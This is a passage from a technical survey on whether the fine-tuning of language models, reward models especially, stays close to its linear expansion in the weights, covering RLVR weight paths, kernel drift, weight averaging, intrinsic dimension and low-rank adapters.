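In work on how weights move over time, "linear" has a different sense. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's value as a function of the training step, leaving out weights that never changed. In 12 RLVR runs, on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the median R² (the share of a weight's variation that the line accounts for) was between 0.73 and 0.87. They also fitted lines to the log-probabilities of words in a fixed set of solutions, with a median R² between 0.73 and 0.84.

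Wang and colleagues tested in two ways whether the paths look straight only because the weights move so little. Among weights that changed by more than 5% of their value, the average R² was still above 0.7. They also raised the learning rate tenfold for a model with 1.5 billion weights, with the results below. The last row is their comparison run with supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Learning rate | Median R², weights | Weights with R² above 0.7 | Median R², log-probabilities |
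|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 10⁻⁶ | 0.845 | 79% | 0.831 |
| RLVR | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.812 | 74% | 0.832 |
| RLVR | 10⁻⁵ | 0.835 | 76% | 0.783 |
| Supervised | 10⁻³ | 0.426 | 26% | 0.344 |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, training became unstable and accuracy on a set of competition math problems fell from 0.42 to 0.32, but the weights still followed nearly straight paths. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent made little difference. Extending the lines from the first 300 steps kept improving accuracy until about step 900, after which accuracy fell.

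Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to the noisy training signal, which lets only the most frequent patterns build up. Consistent with this, randomly flipping the sign of the loss on some words in supervised fine-tuning raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is less convincing, because that run used a learning rate 100 to 1,000 times higher. A weight that follows a random walk has an average R² of about 0.44 against time, so the supervised run looks much like a random walk, unlike the RLVR runs.

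Weights can move in a straight line over time even when the output is not linear in them. In the two-weight network f = a·b from the first section, training from the small start moves both weights from 0.1 to 1.005 along a straight line. If they moved at a constant speed, a straight-line fit of each weight against time would have an R² of exactly 1. The output would curve upward from 0.01 to 1.01, and a straight-line fit to it would have an R² of 0.96. By the measure used for RLVR, this run is almost perfectly linear. But it is far from lazy, because the linear expansion around the starting weights misses most of the rise in output.

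The weights can also follow a curved path in lazy training. Gradient descent on a linear model learns the directions with large kernel eigenvalues first, so the path usually bends.

The RLVR study has a theorem that connects straight paths to laziness, but the theorem assumes laziness. It shows that if the gradients stay close to their initial values, the updates keep pointing in nearly the same direction. To support this assumption, the study cites Malladi and colleagues, who found that only 8 of their 14 tasks met loose criteria for kernel behaviour. Wang and colleagues also checked a single layer and found that the product of the change in its weights and the change in its input contributed very little to the change in its output. This is some evidence that the layer is nearly linear, but the linearization error of the whole network could still be large.

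They don't show whether the same pattern appears when a language model trains against a learned reward model. Training the reward model itself differs even more from what they tested, since it uses a fixed set of comparisons and a different loss.

### Measuring a reward model

Some published work already uses the files needed to measure how far a reward model's weights move in fine-tuning. *DogeRM* (2024) averages the layers of a reward model built on LLaMA-2 7B with those of a supervised model from the same starting point. Subtracting the starting weights from the reward model's weights would give the distance.

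The most useful pair is probably the Tülu 3 8B reward model, released by the Allen Institute for AI, and the supervised Tülu 3 8B checkpoint it started from. The DPO model in the table above started from the same checkpoint, which would allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of preference training. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are another pair, with the same width and depth as the reward model in the worked example. The reward models released with *RewardBench 2* would add several starting points and learning rates.

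Anyone comparing two checkpoints should first check that they are related. Altaf found that the supervised OLMo 2 1B checkpoint had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, and had to use an earlier checkpoint instead. The comparison should also leave out the reward model's new scalar head, which has no counterpart in the language model. Rounding affects the total distance less than it affects the count of changed weights. For OLMo 2 1B, the length of the released bfloat16 update was within 1% of that of the 32-bit reruns, even though nearly half its entries were zero.

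## Whether the model stays linear in its weights

Preference training probably moves a language model's weights by 0.7% of their norm or less. Training over that distance is lazy only if the gradients change little along the way. If the output has slope g and curvature h along the direction of the update, moving a distance d changes it by about g·d + ½·h·d². The linear expansion includes only the first term, so its relative error is about h·d/(2g). A network with the same slope and ten times the curvature reaches the same relative error in a tenth of the distance.

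### Scale and curvature

Chizat and colleagues derive their criterion by looking at a single gradient step. The step lowers the loss by some fraction and changes the network's gradient by some fraction. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the gradient has changed much. For a squared-error loss with targets y, this is guaranteed when

‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖∇²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖∇f(θ₀)‖² ≪ 1

The distance to the target divided by the length of the gradient is roughly how far the weights have to move. The curvature divided by the length of the gradient is the relative change in the gradient per unit of movement. The product of these two ratios estimates how much the gradient will have changed, relative to its initial length, by the time the network reaches the target. A small product is sufficient for lazy training, but training can also be lazy when the product is large.

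The same reasoning works for the Bradley-Terry loss. For one comparison whose score gap starts at zero, the loss is 0.69 and its derivative with respect to the gap has magnitude one half. The criterion then requires the curvature of the score gap, divided by the squared norm of the gap's gradient, to be far below 0.72.

Multiplying the network's output by a constant α multiplies the gradient and the curvature by α, so curvature over squared gradient falls by a factor of α. If the output starts at zero, the distance to the target stays the same, so the whole ratio, distance times curvature over squared gradient, also falls by a factor of α. For the two-weight network f = a·b, the ratio is 50 at the small start, a = b = 0.1. Subtracting the initial output and multiplying the rest by 10,000 reduces the ratio to 0.005 without changing the architecture, the starting weights or the required change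 in output. Training is then lazy, and the weights need to move only from 0.1 to 0.1005 to raise the output by 1.

DPO already contains such a constant, which multiplies a log-probability ratio to give a score. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 means the log-probabilities must change ten times as much to produce the same score gap, which makes training less lazy.

With Adam, multiplying the model's output by α does not make training closer to linear unless the developer also lowers the learning rate or stops earlier. Adam's step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so at a fixed learning rate and number of steps, the weights move about as far as they would without the multiplier. The linearization error and the change in output both grow by a factor of α, so their ratio stays the same.

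Widening a network makes it lazy only under some scalings of its output. Chizat and colleagues consider networks with one hidden layer of m units. If the units' outputs are summed and divided by √m, widening the network makes training lazy. Dividing by m instead gives a different limit, in which the units keep moving and learn features. In a test with 100-dimensional inputs, the error on new data grew with width under the first scaling and stayed near zero under the second. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) likewise treats the linear regime as a by-product of how the network is parametrized and notes that other infinite-width limits can outperform it.

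The criterion describes the start of training, but errors can build up over many steps. For squared error, Chizat and colleagues bound the linearization error, relative to the initial distance from the target, by K² times a version of the ratio that uses worst-case values near the start. K is the number of gradient-descent steps at about the largest stable step size. For 234 steps, the bound guarantees an error below 10% only if this ratio is below 2 × 10⁻⁶. Reward-model recipes use Adam at low learning rates, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly the guarantee weakens as steps increase.

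### Two tests

The first test is the linearization error as a share of the total change in output:

| trained output − linear expansion | / | trained output − initial output |

For a reward model, it makes sense to compute this on score gaps, averaged over held-out comparisons, because only the gaps affect the loss. The linear expansion requires only the derivative of the output in the direction of the update. Standard software computes this derivative without storing any gradients, using a few times the compute of an ordinary evaluation.

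A rougher version needs no derivatives, only the model's outputs at the initial weights, the trained weights and the midpoint between them. If the curvature is constant along the line between the initial and trained weights, the linearization error at the trained weights is four times the gap between the midpoint output and the average of the other two. The evaluation has to use 32-bit weights, because bfloat16 rounding would erase much of a half-sized update.

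The second test is the drift of the tangent kernel K, computed on a sample of responses before and after training:

‖K_after − K_before‖ / ‖K_before‖

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, use a variant that ignores the kernel's overall size. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two kernel matrices, treated as vectors. The two-weight network shows how much the choice of measure can matter.

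| | Large start | Small start | Small start, centred, output × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weight change | 0.5% | 905% | 0.5% |
| Chizat ratio | 0.005 | 50 | 0.005 |
| Linearization error, share of output change | 0.25% | 82% | 0.25% |
| Kernel drift | 1% | 10,000% | 1% |
| Size-free kernel distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The kernel of this network for inputs x and x′ is (a² + b²)·x·x′. Training changes only the factor a² + b², which scales the kernel equally for all pairs of inputs, so the size-free distance stays at zero even if the kernel grows a hundredfold. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that training is lazy, though a large one is strong evidence that it is not.

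The two tests correspond to different parts of the bandit proofs. The linearization error measures how well the linear model predicts the trained network's scores. Kernel drift matters for the uncertainty bonus, which the proofs compute from the initial gradients. A network can pass the first test and fail the second. One example is f = u + 100·u·v, starting from u = v = 0. The first gradient step changes only u, and while v stays at 0 the output is exactly linear in u. But if u reaches 0.1, the gradient has changed from (1, 0) to (1, 10), and the kernel has grown from 1 to 101.

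### Training from random weights

Fort and colleagues tracked the kernel of ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, through 200 epochs of training on the image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed rapidly in the first two or three epochs, then at a slow, steady rate. This pattern also appeared at a constant learning rate, so scheduled reductions in the learning rate do not explain the slowdown.

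They then trained the full network to a chosen epoch, replaced it with its linear expansion at that point, and trained only the expansion from there. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearized training from the initial weights. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as full training. Much of what the network learned early on was therefore a better kernel.

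Fort and colleagues also switched from the normal run to training the full network at the lowest learning rate that still converged within 1,000 epochs. The full network still outperformed the linear expansion when they switched during the first few epochs, but the two performed about equally after later switches. Reward-model recipes also use low learning rates, but this evidence suggests that a low learning rate doesn't guarantee lazy training.

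A reward model starts from a network well past its early training, so the results for late switches are more relevant to it. They are still an imperfect guide, because ResNet20 had learned its kernel from the same labels that Fort and colleagues then used to train the linear expansion, whereas a language model learns its kernel from predicting text, which is a different task from judging responses.

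Linear expansions around random weights can perform very badly. On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues reached a test accuracy of 89.7% with a widened VGG-11 network and 61.7% with the same architecture in the lazy regime. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. The lazy networks reached only 61% and 55% on their training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that training fits some directions of the linear model far more slowly than others.

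Full networks are not always more accurate than linearized ones. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) relabelled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of individual eigenfunctions of the initial kernel, whose eigenvalues rank them by how easily a linearized network learns them. Linearized networks outperformed full ones on these labels. On other tasks, where a hyperplane separated the two classes, the full convolutional networks had a strong advantage. Which network is more accurate therefore depends on the task, but a large accuracy gap in either direction shows that the full network did not train lazily.

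### Fine-tuned image models

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, ran the linearization test on pretrained networks. They fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on eight classification tasks, including car models, traffic signs and satellite photographs. They then inserted the fine-tuned weights into the linear expansion of the network around its pretrained weights. If fine-tuning had been lazy, the expansion would have performed about as well as the fine-tuned network, but the expansion was much less accurate for all three sizes.

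Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also trained the linear expansion itself, which closed most of the gap. They report the average accuracy of a model that combines the updates for all eight tasks, and the share of single-task accuracy that it keeps. Dividing the first by the second gives the approximate single-task accuracies in the next table.

| Model | Pretrained | Expansion at the fine-tuned weights | Expansion trained directly | Fine-tuned network | Share of the gain recovered at the fine-tuned weights |
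|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48% | 70% | 90% | 93% | 47% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55% | 76% | 95% | 94% | 54% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64% | 84% | 95% | 96% | 61% |

Two of these models would, on average, pass the threshold of one half that Malladi and colleagues set for their language tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CLIP does not fine-tune in the linear regime. Their reading is more reasonable because a large part of each gain came from departures from linearity.

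The bandit proofs require a weight vector near the starting weights at which the linear expansion fits the true reward. The success of direct linear training suggests that such vectors can exist for pretrained networks. The proofs also require the network trained by ordinary fine-tuning to stay close to its own linear expansion, and on these tasks it did not.

Pretraining greatly improved the linear model. From random weights, ViT-B/32 reached an average accuracy of 48.5% with full training but only 27.8% with linearized training. For ViT-L/14, linearized training did better, at 24.8% compared with 18.0% for full training, probably because full training from scratch worked poorly for the largest model on such small tasks.

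The recovered share rises with model size, but width cannot explain all of the increase, because ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have the same width and differ in image patch size. Pretrained accuracy also rises from model to model, which fits the argument of Malladi and colleagues that fine-tuning is lazier when the pretrained model is already nearly right.

### A penalty sweep on a language model

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, tests whether a proximity penalty makes fine-tuning lazy. The experiment trains RoBERTa-base with rank-8 low-rank adapters for ten epochs, using AdamW with learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. The two tasks are CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2. The penalty has the same form as in the bandit proofs, except that a rule switches it off whenever moving further from the start would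 still lower the loss. The loss is also scaled differently, so the values of λ can't be compared with λ = 1 in the worked reward model.

In the table below, distance is the length of the weight update, and gap is how far the fine-tuned model's outputs are from those of its linearized counterpart.

| λ | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
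| 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.519 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.822 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.589 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.695 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 0.700 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 1 | 0.615 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.520 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 2 | 0.526 | 1.25 | 79.4% | 0.424 | 2.96 | 92.4% |
| 5 | 0.404 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.369 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.336 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.292 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

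The distance falls with every increase in λ, but the gap sometimes grows. On SST-2, setting λ to 0.1 reduces the distance by 37% and widens the gap by 22%. On CoLA, the gap is larger at λ = 5 than at any other nonzero λ. Across the full SST-2 sweep, the distance falls by a factor of 8.6. An ordinary second-order error along a fixed direction would then fall by a factor of about 74, but the gap falls by only 39%.

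One possible reason is that the study's proof compares the penalized network with a linear model trained separately and without a penalty. As λ grows, the network stays near its starting point while the linear model keeps learning, so the gap between them cannot vanish. Even for an exactly linear network, the bound is zero without a penalty but positive with one. If the experiment makes the same comparison, the gap combines the effect of curvature with the effect of penalizing only one model.

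The size of the gap is also hard to judge, because the study does not report how much fine-tuning changed the outputs in total. It does report the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ. Without a penalty, the divergence is 0.21 on CoLA and 0.54 on SST-2, and at λ = 50 it is still 0.11 and 0.32. If these are averages per example in natural units, a divergence of 0.21 would arise if one model gave an answer a probability of 90% and the other about 61%. For 0.54, the second probability would be about 40%.

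*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* reports that accuracy is largely unaffected for λ up to 10, and its numbers support this. At λ = 50, accuracy is lower than without a penalty, by 5.1 points on CoLA and 2.3 points on SST-2. Moderate penalties slightly improved accuracy on SST-2, so staying close to the pretrained weights did little harm to accuracy over most of the range. The sweep has only one snapshot per setting, so small differences between rows may be noise.

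The bounds also assume limits on how fast the output and its gradient change as the weights move. An appendix tries to estimate the first limit, but it divides differences in output by differences between inputs, which measures sensitivity to the text rather than to the weights.

The experiment also does not measure linearity in the model's full weights. Low-rank adapters are usually initialized with one of their two thin matrices at zero, which makes the gradient for the second matrix zero at initialization. A linear expansion in the adapter weights therefore treats the second matrix as frozen. The result could differ if all the model's weights were trained.

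For standard reward-model training, the most relevant row is λ = 0, which the paper's own analysis of linearity does not cover.

### Useful kernels without lazy training

Some researchers have successfully used the tangent kernel to predict the results of fine-tuning, which can look like evidence of lazy training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* computes the kernel on 32 training examples before fine-tuning, adds a small constant to its largest and smallest eigenvalues, and divides the larger sum by the smaller. This condition number was lower for the tasks on which the model later did better.

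| Task | Condition number before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 9.6 | 89.5% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 39 | 88.2% |
| SST-2 | 451 | 83.6% |
| CoLA | 2,320 | 73.3% |

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the initial kernel correctly ranked labels by how hard they were to learn, even where full and linearized networks differed greatly in accuracy, so such a ranking does not establish laziness. Full networks also took longer to fit the harder labels and moved further in weight space. The kernel changed during training and became better aligned with the labels, which helped the networks fit the training data faster but sometimes reduced their accuracy on new images.

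The 32-example kernels also give little information about the smallest eigenvalue, which the bandit proofs require to be above zero. Across five random samples, the condition number stayed between 26 and 37, while the smallest eigenvalue varied by a factor of about 640. The added constant of 10⁻⁴ hid this variation because it was far larger than any of the smallest eigenvalues.

In *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) go further and replace fine-tuning with kernel regression. They want to estimate how much each training example helps a language model, which would otherwise require fine-tuning on a huge number of subsets of the data. They compute the kernel once and reuse parts of it for every subset. They report that the method outperforms others at tasks such as finding wrong labels, and they extend it to large language models.

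For that purpose, the kernel only has to reproduce the relative value of training examples. Wang and colleagues' formula also differs from the linear expansion, because it fits the labels directly and leaves out the pretrained model's initial output. They justify the substitution by citing Malladi and colleagues, whose results were mixed.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

Weight averaging provides some evidence from reward models themselves. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model with different training settings, then averaged their weights. The averaged model worked well, although averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one.

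If a score is linear in the weights between two models A and B, averaging their weights gives a model whose score is exactly the average of their scores. Comparing that model's score with the average therefore tests linearity. This is the midpoint test from above, with A and B as the endpoints.

A reward model can pass this test without being linear around its pretrained weights. Suppose the score is u + 9u² + v and training starts at u = v = 0. Two runs end at (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with scores of 10.1 and 9.9. Averaging their weights gives a score of 10, the average of the two scores, but the linear expansion around the start gives 1.1 and 0.9. The runs share the movement in u, in which the score is strongly curved, and differ only in v, in which it is linear. Fine-tuning runs on the same comparisons probably also share much of what they learn.

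Fort and colleagues observed something similar in image classifiers. They copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on differently ordered data. When they made the copies after the first few epochs, error did not rise along the straight line between the copies' final weights. By then the kernel had already changed a great deal since initialization.

The converse does hold. If the expansion around the pretrained weights is accurate to within ε at A, B and their midpoint, the two kinds of average can differ by at most 2ε, so a large difference would show that training was not lazy.

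Ramé and colleagues report that averaging weights was more robust than averaging predictions when the data shifted or some preference labels were wrong. The two methods give the same result for a model that is linear in its weights, so any such advantage must come from nonlinearity. They mostly compared accuracies, which don't give the size of the linearization error because two models can rank the same pairs correctly and still assign very different scores.

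DogeRM's layer averaging is even weaker evidence, because it combines a reward model with a supervised model and its success shows only that the combined model remains useful.

### Tangent kernels in preference optimization

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the tangent kernel to study how one training step on one response changes the probabilities of others, in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The corresponding calculation for a reward model is short. A gradient-descent step of size η on a comparison with score gap z changes the score of any other response x by about

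η · (1 − σ(z)) · ( K(x, y⁺) − K(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ and y⁻ stand for the preferred and rejected responses together with their prompt. The score of x rises if its gradient resembles that of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. If the two responses have nearly the same gradient, the step has little effect on any score, their own included.

Ren and Sutherland use this kind of analysis to explain why DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses as well as rejected ones. Reducing the probability of a response that is already unlikely moves probability towards whatever is already most likely under the model, which may be neither the preferred response nor the rejected one.

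The formula holds for a small step at any point in training if K is computed from the current weights. To add up the steps over a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. This assumption is weaker than a fixed kernel, because all the influences could grow in proportion. The bandit proofs also require the sizes of the influences to stay stable, because their error bars apply to the actual differences in reward.

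### Measuring a reward model's linearity

No published work appears to measure linearization error or kernel drift for a standard reward model. The midpoint test would take little compute on the released Tülu 3 reward model and the supervised checkpoint it started from, because it only requires scoring a set of held-out comparisons three times.

The scalar head complicates this test because the supervised checkpoint doesn't contain the head's initial weights. One solution is to keep the trained head fixed and interpolate only the language model's weights. That would measure how far the hidden states depart from linearity but miss the effect of the head and the language model changing together. A developer training a new reward model could save the initial head and run the full test.

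Measuring kernel drift takes more work but is possible on a small sample. It requires one set of gradients from before training and one from after. For 32 responses in an 8-billion-weight model, each set takes up about 512 gigabytes.

The expansion could predict scores closely in such a test and still be too inaccurate for the regret theorem. Suppose it predicted every score to within 0.01, when the true rewards range from −1 to 1. Over 60,000 rounds, the error term in Verma and colleagues' proof would be 6 × 60,000 × 0.01, or 3,600, but their theorem requires it to be at most 1.

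## Low intrinsic dimension and low-rank adapters

Researchers have repeatedly shown that they can fine-tune a language model by adjusting very few parameters. This is not evidence that fine-tuning is lazy, because a network's output can be strongly nonlinear in its weights even along a single direction. Conversely, a model that is exactly linear in its weights can need thousands of directions to fit its data.

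### Training in a random subspace

Most published figures for intrinsic dimension come from a procedure introduced by Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They write the weights as

θ = θ₀ + P·z

where θ₀ holds the D initial weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Only z trains. Each column of P has length 1 and the columns are nearly perpendicular, so a unit step in z moves the weights by about one unit. The experimenter repeats the training with larger and larger d. The smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of full training is the measured intrinsic dimension.

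Li and colleagues illustrate intrinsic dimension with a toy problem. Out of 1,000 weights, the first 100 must sum to 1, the next 100 to 2, and so on for ten groups. The solutions form a flat set with 990 dimensions, so a random subspace needs ten dimensions to meet it, one for each constraint. The sums are linear in the weights, so training on this problem is exactly lazy. But ten curved constraints could give the same intrinsic dimension, because it measures how many constraints training has to satisfy and ignores their curvature.

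A network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained from random weights to recognize handwritten digits, had 199,210 weights but an intrinsic dimension of only about 750. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

The 90% threshold is a practical choice. When Li and colleagues instead required performance indistinguishable from full training, the measured dimension varied widely and was sometimes close to D. The threshold is also lenient for preference data, where guessing is right half the time. If a fully trained reward model reached 80% accuracy, a restricted model would pass at 72%, even though its gain over guessing would be less than three quarters of the fully trained model's.

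*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the measured intrinsic dimension also depends on the optimizer, because training may fail to find a solution that the subspace contains. In the same paper, removing small weights and retraining the rest often reached low loss with fewer trainable parameters than training along random directions.

A network can have a low intrinsic dimension without pretraining. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes networks that approximate solutions of differential equations. Trained from random weights, these networks reached the same loss in a random 10-dimensional subspace as with all their weights free, although training in the subspace took longer.

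### Pretrained language models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the procedure to BERT and RoBERTa, two families of masked language models. They used two tasks: MRPC, which involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and has about 3,700 training examples, and QQP, which involves the same judgment about two questions and has about 363,000. For each model and task, they ran 100 subspace trainings with d between 10 and 10,000, and tried four learning rates for each. They also trained the new classification head inside the subspace.

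An ordinary random matrix for RoBERTa-Large would take 1.42 terabytes at d = 1,000, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured random transform that needs far less memory. They also tried a variant with a trainable multiplier for each layer, which lets training concentrate on the layers that matter most. The table gives the measured intrinsic dimensions.

| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer multipliers | QQP, plain | QQP, layer multipliers |
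|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The best-known result, that about 200 parameters are enough for MRPC, comes from the variant with layer multipliers. In that variant the weight change is a product of trainable numbers, so the reachable weights don't form a flat subspace. The variant with only plain random directions matches the definition, and its figure is 322. QQP has about 100 times as much data as MRPC, but fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large on it took only 2.4 times as many of these directions.

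Aghajanyan and colleagues then measured the intrinsic dimension of MRPC on a wider set of pretrained models from eight families. It tended to be lower for larger models, but the families differ in their pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. In a cleaner experiment, they pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily as pretraining went on and stayed higher for hard tasks than for easy ones.

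A falling intrinsic dimension fits the idea that a better pretrained model has less left to learn. Malladi and colleagues derive lazy fine-tuning from a similar idea, but they also need the loss derivatives to vanish as the model widens. The fall in intrinsic dimension could mean only that the model has fewer things to correct, and each correction might still require a strongly nonlinear change.

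### How a low-rank adapter works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took these results as their inspiration. Instead of random directions through all the weights, they restrict the update of each chosen weight matrix W₀ to a product of two thin matrices. The layer then computes

W₀·x + (α/r)·B·A·x

W₀ stays frozen, and only A and B are trained. A has r rows and B has r columns, so the update B·A has rank at most r. The constant α sets the size of the update, and dividing the update by r reduces the need to retune the learning rate when r changes. After training, the developer can add the update to W₀, so the model runs as fast as the original.

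An adapter of rank r has r·(n_in + n_out) trainable weights, where n_in and n_out are the matrix's input and output sizes. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 and mentions 4,096 as a typical matrix size. With those values, an adapter has 65,536 weights and the full matrix has 16.8 million. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes 4.2 million weights, or about 0.05% of an eight-billion-weight model.

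A starts with random Gaussian entries and B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. If G is the gradient with respect to the full matrix, the gradients for B and A are G·Aᵀ and Bᵀ·G, each multiplied by α/r. The gradient for A is zero at the start because B is zero, so the first training step moves only B. A begins to move once B is no longer zero.

Very low ranks were enough when Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, to turn questions into database queries. Adapting the query and value matrices of the attention layers gave an accuracy of 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, with a typical fluctuation of 0.5 points, while full fine-tuning reached 73.8%. Adapting only the query matrices gave 68.8% at rank 1 and 70.5% at rank 4. Hu and colleagues warn that a small rank won't suffice for every task, for example if the new task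 is in a different language from the pretraining data.

The two-weight network f = a·b·x from the first section is a rank-one adapter on a single weight. Suppose b starts at 0 and training must raise the output by 1 at x = 1. Gradient descent with small steps keeps a² − b² constant, which determines the final weights.

| | a starts at 1 | a starts at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Final a and b | 1.27 and 0.79 | 10.0005 and 0.1 |
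| Tangent kernel, before and after | 1 → 2.24 | 100 → 100.02 |
| Linear expansion at the final weights | 0.79 | 0.99995 |

The output is exactly linear in the product a·b, which is the change an adapter makes to the full weight. The only nonlinearity comes from writing that change as a product. A model can therefore be lazy in its full weights but not in its adapter weights.

### From few directions to laziness

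The inference from few directions to lazy training needs four steps:

1. Training succeeds even when the weights can move in only a few directions.
2. Unrestricted training therefore also moves the weights in only a few directions.
3. An update in a few directions is a small update.
4. A small update keeps the output linear in the weights.

The experiments support the opening step, subject to the lenient threshold. Each of the others fails for some simple model.

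Finding a solution with restricted training does not show where unrestricted training would end up. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix starts at zero, the score of response i is the i-th entry on its diagonal, and each of the 4,096 responses should get a score of 1. Gradient descent on the full matrix changes only the diagonal and ends at the identity matrix, which has rank 4,096. A matrix filled with ones gives the same scores but has rank 1, so a developer who succeeded with a rank-one adapter could not infer the rank of the update from full training.

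A low-rank update can still be large. The all-ones matrix has rank one, but its norm is 4,096, which is 64 times the norm of the identity. A rank-one update c·u·vᵀ can have any size, because c can be any number. Hu and colleagues measured a rank-4 update to a query matrix in GPT-3. The update had a norm of 6.91 and the original matrix 61.95, a relative change of 11%. In the four directions that the update used, the original matrix had a norm of only 0.32, so the update was about 22 times as large there. The rank-64 update was smaller than the rank-4 update, with a norm of 3.57.

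Training in a random subspace can force the weights to move further than training in the full space would. If a score is linear in the D weights and has to rise by 1, the shortest move follows the gradient. Only a fraction √(d/D) of the gradient's length lies within a random subspace of d dimensions, so the shortest move within that subspace is √(D/d) times as long. For RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million weights and a subspace of 322 dimensions, it is about 1,000 times as long. The published successes at training in few dimensions are therefore no evidence that the weights stayed inside any particular radius.

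A small update can still change the output nonlinearly, as with sin(1000w) in the first section, even when the intrinsic dimension is low. The model f = sin(100z) has an intrinsic dimension of one. Moving z from 0 to just 0.0157 raises its output from 0 to 1, but the linear expansion around z = 0 predicts an output of 1.57.

| Example | Random directions for an exact fit | Rank of the update | Length of the update | Linear in the weights |
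|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(100z) | 1 | 1 | 0.0157 | No |
| Diagonal scores, gradient descent | 4,096 | 4,096 | 64 | Yes |
| Diagonal scores, all-ones update | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 | Yes |

The diagonal example also shows that, conversely, laziness does not imply few directions. A linear model needs n random directions to match n independent targets exactly. If it only has to rank n comparisons correctly and the preferences are random, it needs about n/2, by a classical result of Thomas Cover. A lazy reward model could therefore need about 30,000 directions to fit 60,000 random preferences. Real preferences follow patterns, so far fewer may be enough.

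Intrinsic dimension also differs from the effective dimension d̃ in the regret bound, so a reward model that trains well in a few hundred dimensions can still have a useless bound. The effective dimension depends only on the gradients of the responses, while the intrinsic dimension also depends on the labels. For example, if people always preferred the longer response, a single well-chosen direction might capture the labels, but the gradients could still spread over thousands of directions and make d̃ large.

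### What laziness implies for adapters

If fine-tuning is lazy, two theorems describe what adapters do. Malladi and colleagues proved the first. At the start of training, the gradient for B is the full gradient G multiplied by a random matrix. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, such random projections approximately preserve inner products, and the tangent kernel consists of inner products. If the rank is large enough, the adapter's kernel is therefore close to that of full fine-tuning for every pair of training examples, with high probability. If full fine-tuning with gradient descent is lazy, so is adapter training, and both follow nearly the same path.

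The adapter rank r needed depends on how accurate the kernel must be. If a response's gradient for one matrix has rank one, the typical error in the response's kernel value with itself is √(2/r) of that value, or 50% at rank 8. Errors in different matrices are independent, so if 64 adapted matrices contribute equally, the error at rank 8 falls to about 6%. Reducing it to 1% would take a rank of about 313.

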